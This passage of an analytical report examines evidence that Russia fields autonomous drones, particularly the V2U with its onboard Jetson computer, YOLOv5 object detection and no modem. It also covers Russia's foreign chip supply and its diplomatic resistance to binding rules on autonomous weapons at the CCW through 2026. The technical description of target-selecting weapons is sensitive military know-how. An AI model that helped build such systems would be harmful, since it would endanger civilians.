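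The V2U is a smaller loitering munition with a warhead of up to 3 kg and a range of 40 to 60 km, or more than 100 km with a petrol engine. Much of the public knowledge of the hardware in all three weapons comes from Ukraine's military intelligence agency, which publishes a database of parts from captured and crashed Russian weapons. Ukraine has an interest in showing that sanctioned parts still reach Russia and that Russian weapons are dangerous, but physical parts are harder to fake than claims about performance.

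| Weapon | What the evidence shows | Who examined it | Does it choose its own targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet | Strike footage consistent with human control; an Nvidia Jetson TX2 computer in a different ZALA drone, the 421-16E | Ukrainian specialists and military intelligence | Not shown |
| Geran (Shahed-type) | An Nvidia Jetson Orin kit in one Shahed-136 | Ukrainian military intelligence | Not shown |
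| V2U | A Jetson Orin on a Chinese circuit board, a laser altimeter and, in later examples, no modem | Ukrainian military intelligence and other specialists | Probably |

Nvidia's Jetson computers are small enough to run neural networks inside a drone. Finding one in a weapon shows that the weapon could recognise images on board, but doesn't show that it selects targets. Some versions of the Geran reportedly have computer-vision targeting and autonomous navigation, but it is unclear how many do, or whether the software chooses among targets or only steers towards a chosen one. The Garpiya A1, a near-copy of the Geran, is getting new targeting systems to make it more autonomous, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is committed to advancing drone technology*. This could mean anything from better steering to selecting targets independently.

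The V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for mobile phone networks, so an operator could have been in contact with them. Those from October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication, so nobody could approve or stop an attack once the drone was in the air. Ukrainian examiners also report that the V2U runs YOLOv5, a widely used neural network that detects objects in images. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat.

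"Likely" seems right. A drone without a radio could fly to coordinates its crew entered before launch. The camera, computer and recognition software make a search for targets a much better explanation, but they don't show how the software chose a target in any particular attack.

In the most striking reported case, in May 2025, seven V2Us are said to have left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled it and attacked together. But operators may have redirected them, since the first known V2Us without modems appeared only later. The suggestion that V2Us coordinate by recognising coloured markings on each other's wings is, as Bondar acknowledges, an inference from how they look and fly.

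People decide where to send even a fully autonomous V2U and which images to train it on. But its software probably selects the target once it arrives, which would make the V2U an autonomous weapon. There is no comparable evidence for the Lancet or the Geran.

### Why companies with civilian customers do better

Bondar finds that Russia integrates AI most successfully in companies that sell to both civilian and military customers. These companies collect more varied data, test their software in daily use and can keep retraining it. The main evidence is a comparison of ZALA Aero with Kronshtadt, a private company that relies on state defence contracts.

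ZALA's civilian drones look for faults in energy infrastructure and help emergency services find fires and floods. Software called IRRA analyses the video on board, marks anything unusual and sends its coordinates to the ground. The name resembles the Lancet operator's "Ira", which suggests that the military drones use the same software. The link is plausible, but it depends on one soldier's remark and a similar name, and ZALA says little about its military AI.

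Kronshtadt delivered less than it promised. From 2021 it advertised AI to assist operators of its large Orion drone, as well as a combat aircraft, the Grom, that would direct a swarm of ten smaller drones. Ukrainian forces repeatedly shot down Orions, and specialists who took them apart found many commercial American parts but no advanced computer for running AI on board. In 2023 Kronshtadt turned to another manufacturer for help with swarm software, and in 2024 the Grom was still in development. By August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

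Two companies are a small sample, and they differ in more than civilian sales. Kronshtadt lost a major investor, had heavy debts and built large, expensive aircraft that are hard to protect from air defences, while ZALA had Kalashnikov's backing. Kronshtadt also did some real AI work, including a system for retraining image-recognition networks that it developed with a state aviation institute. And the Molniya came from volunteers working in garages, not from either kind of company. The comparison supports a narrower conclusion, that frequent use and fresh data help more than ambitious plans and a single state customer.

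The ministry therefore influences military AI less by designing it than by choosing what to buy, paying for mass production and controlling access to combat data. Belousov appears to accept this. He told war correspondents that he was fully satisfied with decentralised production, including "garage-level" development, and that he wanted a civilian partner for AI in air defence. The data showcase may become his strongest source of influence, because even a company with years of pipeline footage needs the pictures of camouflaged vehicles under fire that the ministry's drone units have.

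### Foreign chips

None of these developers can do without foreign electronics. Jamming makes it impractical to run a drone's AI on a distant server, so the drone has to carry its own processor, memory and sensors. The 705 AI-related components that Bondar examined came from the Ukrainian database, which listed more than 5,350 parts in January 2026. They consisted of 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. The shares by location of the manufacturer's headquarters were:

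| Component | United States | Other large suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 57% | Switzerland, more than 20% |
| Memory | 69% | None close to the American share |
| Sensors | 38% | China, 16%; Japan, 15% |

Companies based in China made less than 9 percent of all the components, but China has become the main route by which Western chips reach Russia. India was the second-largest supplier of restricted technology in 2024, and its exports included servers with about $300 million worth of Nvidia chips.

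The count includes every processor that could run AI, whether or not it did, but only among the parts that Ukraine recovered and listed. It cannot show how many Russian drones would lose their AI if the supply stopped. Most of the parts are ordinary commercial electronics with many civilian buyers, which makes the supply hard to stop.

Putin said in November 2025 that defence must rely only on AI developed in Russia. But the V2U, Russia's most autonomous known weapon, has an American computer on a Chinese circuit board and runs a publicly available neural network.

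## Russia's position on autonomous weapons at the UN, 2014 to 2026

States began discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva in 2014, when most such weapons were still plans. By November 2026 Russia was probably using one, the V2U, in Ukraine, and its diplomats were still opposing a treaty. They argued that existing law is enough and that each state should decide for itself how people control its weapons.

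### How the CCW works

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. The CCW is a framework for five protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it.

The parties meet every year and hold a larger Review Conference about every five years. After three years of informal meetings, the 2016 Review Conference created the Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group can do only what its mandate allows. A mandate to "consider" autonomous weapons doesn't let it negotiate a treaty, so states have argued for years over which verbs the mandate should use.

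All these bodies decide by consensus, so a text passes only if none of the 128 parties objects. Russia can therefore block a protocol without allies. It can also delay discussion of weapons by withholding agreement on a meeting's agenda or rules of procedure.

The UN General Assembly in New York decides by majority vote, but its resolutions don't bind states. Supporters of a treaty have a majority there, whereas Russia has a veto in Geneva. This is probably one reason Russia insists on keeping the talks in Geneva.

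### Who speaks for Russia

The Foreign Ministry presents Russia's position on autonomous weapons at the UN. Oleg Postnikov headed its department for non-proliferation and arms control in October 2026, according to Kommersant's *Россия не поддержала запрет на оружие с ИИ* (2026). His deputy, Konstantin Vorontsov, told the UN about the 2022 Concept on AI weapons and has presented Russia's position at the General Assembly and to Russian state media.

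There is no firm evidence on whether the Ministry of Defence sends officers to Geneva, drafts Russia's papers or has to approve them. It very likely has some say in them, because they discuss weapon tests, crew training and legal reviews, which are its responsibility.

One hint about where the decisions are made comes from the November 2026 conference, where the head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The source is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), by a treaty advocate at the campaign group Lex International who was passing on hallway talk. If the report is true, someone in Moscow set the limits, but it could have been either ministry or the Kremlin.

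### Russia's argument

Russia set out its approach in a March 2024 working paper, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Russia's later papers and speeches repeat most of the same arguments. Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, summarises Russia's case in the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026).

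Russia's main argument is that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already covers autonomous weapons. This law requires commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. The law "does not need to be modernized or adapted", according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024).

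Russia also relies on weapon reviews, the legal checks that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires of each state. In a June 2026 paper on military AI, Russia points out that Article 36 does not prescribe how to carry out a review or oblige a state to share the results. Russia considers this flexibility an advantage. Because states need not share results, outsiders can't tell whether Russia reviewed the V2U, or what it concluded.

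Russia holds that the commander who assigns a mission and orders it remains accountable. In 2019, Russia and the other states agreed on 11 guiding principles, one of which is that people must stay responsible for decisions to use weapons because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want an international standard for human control, often called "meaningful human control". Russia accepts that people must keep control but rejects any common standard for it. In 2021 it declared itself committed to human control over these weapons, however advanced they become. In *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, Vorontsov (2025) told the General Assembly that states should choose the forms of control and that direct control should not be the only option.

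Russia also argues that it is too early for restrictions because states have not agreed on what they are restricting. The Russian Federation (2018) wanted a definition that would not sort weapons into "bad" and "good" ones or hold back peaceful robotics. In later papers, Russia asked for a definition that also covers future technology and that soldiers, engineers, lawyers and ethicists all understand the same way. In June 2026 Russia still said talks on prohibitions would be premature until states had a "basic language". The argument is partly circular, since agreeing on a definition also requires consensus, which Russia can withhold.

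Much of Russia's position dates from the group's first years. Russia refused any ban in 2017. In an early submission, it questioned whether a preventive ban would serve its purpose while the technology was so poorly understood, according to Eurasia Review's *New Technologies Demand New Laws And Ethics*. Before a session in August 2018, Foreign Ministry sources told Kommersant that Russia would oppose the 26 countries then seeking a ban, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Opposes Killer Robot Ban, Media Reports* (2018).

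Russia has continued to oppose a ban, prefer the CCW and insist on national discretion. But it has probably now fielded an autonomous weapon, which makes it harder to call a ban preventive.

### The forms of control Russia accepts

The Russian Federation's June 2026 paper lists ways to keep human control. They closely match the measures that Mako describes.

| Measure | When it applies |
|---|---|
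| Make the system more reliable and tolerant of faults | Design |
| Test it in real operating conditions | Before service |
| Control the production of its parts and of the whole weapon | Manufacture |
| Let only trained people operate it | Before a mission |
| Limit the types of target | Planning a mission |
| Limit how long, how widely and on what scale it operates | Planning a mission |
| Intervene in time and switch it off | During an attack |
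| Control its dismantling and disposal | After service |

These are sensible precautions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, also wants limits on targets, area and duration, but it wants them to be binding. Russia calls its measures "possible methods" and doesn't require any particular combination of them.

Only one of the measures, timely intervention, needs contact with the weapon after launch, so a state could send a drone without a radio to hunt for vehicles in a set area for an hour and still describe it as under human control. The later V2Us, which had no modem, may fit that description. However, "human control" usually means that an operator can intervene as the weapon chooses and attacks a target, according to Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ* (2026).

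The paper is also inconsistent about reliability. Russia lists it first among the control measures but elsewhere objects to discussing "reliability, explainability and traceability" on the grounds that such categories are subjective and not legal. Russia seems willing to let a state choose to pursue reliability but not to let others measure it.

### Does autonomy make attacks more lawful?

Russia argues that autonomous weapons could comply with the law better than people do. In its 2019 paper, it said that operators make mistakes, get tired or stressed, and have moral and religious attitudes that affect what they do. It said more automation could make strikes on military targets more accurate and reduce accidental strikes on civilians. It also proposed using such weapons to destroy military targets, guard sites such as nuclear plants and dams, and eliminate terrorist groups.

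The point about fatigue and error is plausible, but the one about moral attitudes is less reassuring, because an operator's conscience can also stop an unlawful attack. Russia repeats in its 2024 and 2025 statements and its June 2026 paper that machines can be more accurate than people, but it gives no test results or combat data.

Mako tests the claim against the war in Ukraine and concludes that Russian drones have made compliance worse. The Lieber Institute article reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, with casualties up 120 percent on 2024. These figures probably come from UN monitors, since Mako cites UN reports and Human Rights Watch investigations for the wider pattern of attacks. Mako uses the figures as evidence about Russia, but the article's wording does not limit them to Russian drones.

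People steer most short-range drones. Mako's own example is a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which the enemy cannot jam. The operator sees the target and can call off the attack until the last moment, and Russian forces have used this control to hunt civilians. So the figures are good evidence that human control does not guarantee lawful use, but little evidence about whether autonomous weapons would do better or worse.

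A fair test would compare civilian harm from autonomous and human-operated weapons on similar missions, but no such comparison is known. Even a favourable result would not settle the matter, because a more accurate machine might reduce accidents but would not help civilians whom a commander had decided to attack.

### Disputes over observers and votes, 2023 to 2025

In its June 2026 paper, Russia argues that non-governmental groups should have only an advisory, "depoliticized" role in talks on military AI. Russia had already acted on a similar view at the CCW. It objected to observers at the annual meeting in November 2023, so the parties held the whole meeting informally and negotiated the outcome in private, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*.

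A year later Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers, and the parties again met informally. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes this as taking the conference hostage. Varella wrote it for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament campaign group that had a stake in the dispute because it is an observer at such meetings. The November 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, with no general debate, and set the dates for the 2026 talks.

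The 2023 meeting gave the experts a new mandate, which ran until 2026. They were to "formulate by consensus" elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", as the chair reminded them in a recorded session (UN, 2026). This meant the instrument could be a treaty or a political declaration. Russia welcomed the mandate and had little reason to object, since the wording committed nobody to binding rules.

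In New York, Russia voted against the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in both 2023 and 2024. In the 2024 committee vote it also opposed ten individual paragraphs and abstained on the others put to a separate vote. The Russian Foreign Ministry gave several reasons:

- The resolution would start a rival set of talks in New York and undermine the expert group.
- It dwelt on the dangers of autonomous weapons and neglected their advantages.
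- It gave too much weight to ethics and human rights, which cannot alone justify a ban.
- It used "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethal autonomous weapons systems" inconsistently.

Russia voted against the 2025 resolution as well, in the Assembly's First Committee that November and again in the full Assembly. The United States, Israel, Belarus and North Korea also opposed it. In late October Vorontsov had told the committee there were "no convincing grounds" for additional restrictions.

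### Russia's June 2026 paper and the experts' report

The June 2026 paper covers all military uses of AI, including logistics and intelligence, and much of it is about where states should discuss them. Russia wants the expert group to continue after 2026 and would accept discussion in the UN Disarmament Commission, which makes recommendations by consensus. It opposes a new UN working group, and calls the international summits on "responsible" military AI destructive because only some states attend.

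Russia's objection to the word "responsible" has some merit. Russia asks who decides whether a state's use of AI is responsible, and by what criteria, and it suspects that leading countries want rules that suit themselves and constrain others. But Russia also opposes international oversight and wants any exchange of information to be voluntary, which would leave each state as the main judge of its own conduct.

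The experts were meanwhile working on a draft that called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to Al-Monitor (2026). In March their chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that states would realistically miss the UN secretary-general's deadline for a binding agreement that year. At the last session, from 31 August to 4 September, the group adopted its report by consensus. The report sets out basic ideas, agreed by the group, on what these weapons are and how states may use them, but it is not binding.

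Løvold calls the report heavily watered down. Even so, it weakened Russia's argument that states lacked a common language, because Russia had now agreed to some. Russia still argued for waiting, and in October Postnikov told the news agency Interfax that it did not support the efforts of "radically minded states" to ban autonomous weapons immediately.

Many of the states seeking a treaty asked for less than that. On 22 October a coalition of 50 states, including France and Germany, called for a mandate to negotiate. A group led by Ireland proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 to produce a draft protocol, according to a Guardian report that Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) summarises. The protocol could have prohibited some weapons and regulated others.

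### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November, and Russia held up the proceedings in another dispute over observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Løvold adds that Russia blocked the agenda.

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a protocol within a year. A proposal with a 2028 deadline had wider support, from a clear majority by Løvold's account. The supporters then gave ground step by step. This is the sequence as Løvold tells it:

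| Time | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same text, with the key parts in square brackets to mark disagreement; "consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
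| Friday night | Replace this first with a plain protocol, then with an instrument that is presumed to be a protocol, then with an instrument containing "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions disappear |
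| Saturday, about 5:00 | The conference adopts a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By 2:00 on Saturday the majority had stopped insisting that the result be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. "Elaborate" can include drafting a treaty, but unlike "negotiate" it doesn't imply that states have agreed to try to reach one.

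The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), also reported an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. Kommersant confirms that the talks ended at about five on Saturday morning. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), the Guardian blamed the collapse of talks about a negotiating mandate on Russian objections that an all-night session failed to overcome.

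None of these reports confirms the intermediate drafts, which delegates saw on a screen in a closed meeting. Løvold's sequence is detailed and fits the known start and finish, so it is probably broadly right. The claim about missing instructions is weaker, and a delegation may say this as a negotiating tactic.

### Russia, the United States and Israel

Kommersant, citing Reuters, reported that about 100 states wanted regulation as soon as possible and that Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them. All three argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The three countries played different roles in Geneva.

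The United States proposed instead a five-year mandate to work on a non-binding agreement. Løvold writes that American and Russian diplomats both gradually weakened the text during the week, as they had with the experts' report in September. The reports describe Israel only as an opponent of binding rules and do not identify any particular phrase it blocked.

Most of the documented obstruction came from Russia, which disrupted the opening and made the objections reported in the last hours. But this doesn't prove that Russia alone prevented a mandate to negotiate. The United States might have blocked the 2:00 text if Russia had accepted it, but didn't have to because Russia objected.

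Moscow gave its usual reasons in public. On the conference's first day, RT's *МИД России выступил против новых ограничений на автономное оружие* (2026) quoted Vorontsov as saying that Russia did not agree that the time had come for new restrictions or prohibitions. He wanted a "balanced" mandate that reflected every party's position, which under consensus meant, in effect, a mandate Russia could accept.

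The Associated Press gives a simpler motive, that Russia and the United States want fewer limits on developing these weapons. This is plausible for Russia, which had promised its troops many more drones with automatic target lock. A rule that an operator must be able to call off an attack could outlaw the later V2Us and perhaps the Molniya. No Russian official has given this as a reason.

The experts now have until 2028. The conference president said they would work out which weapons the law should prohibit and which it could regulate, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *各国同意两年内制定监管致命自主武器协议* (2026). That goes further than the adopted wording, and Russia can veto it. Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW, as others did with anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Russia could not veto such a treaty but would not have to join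 it.
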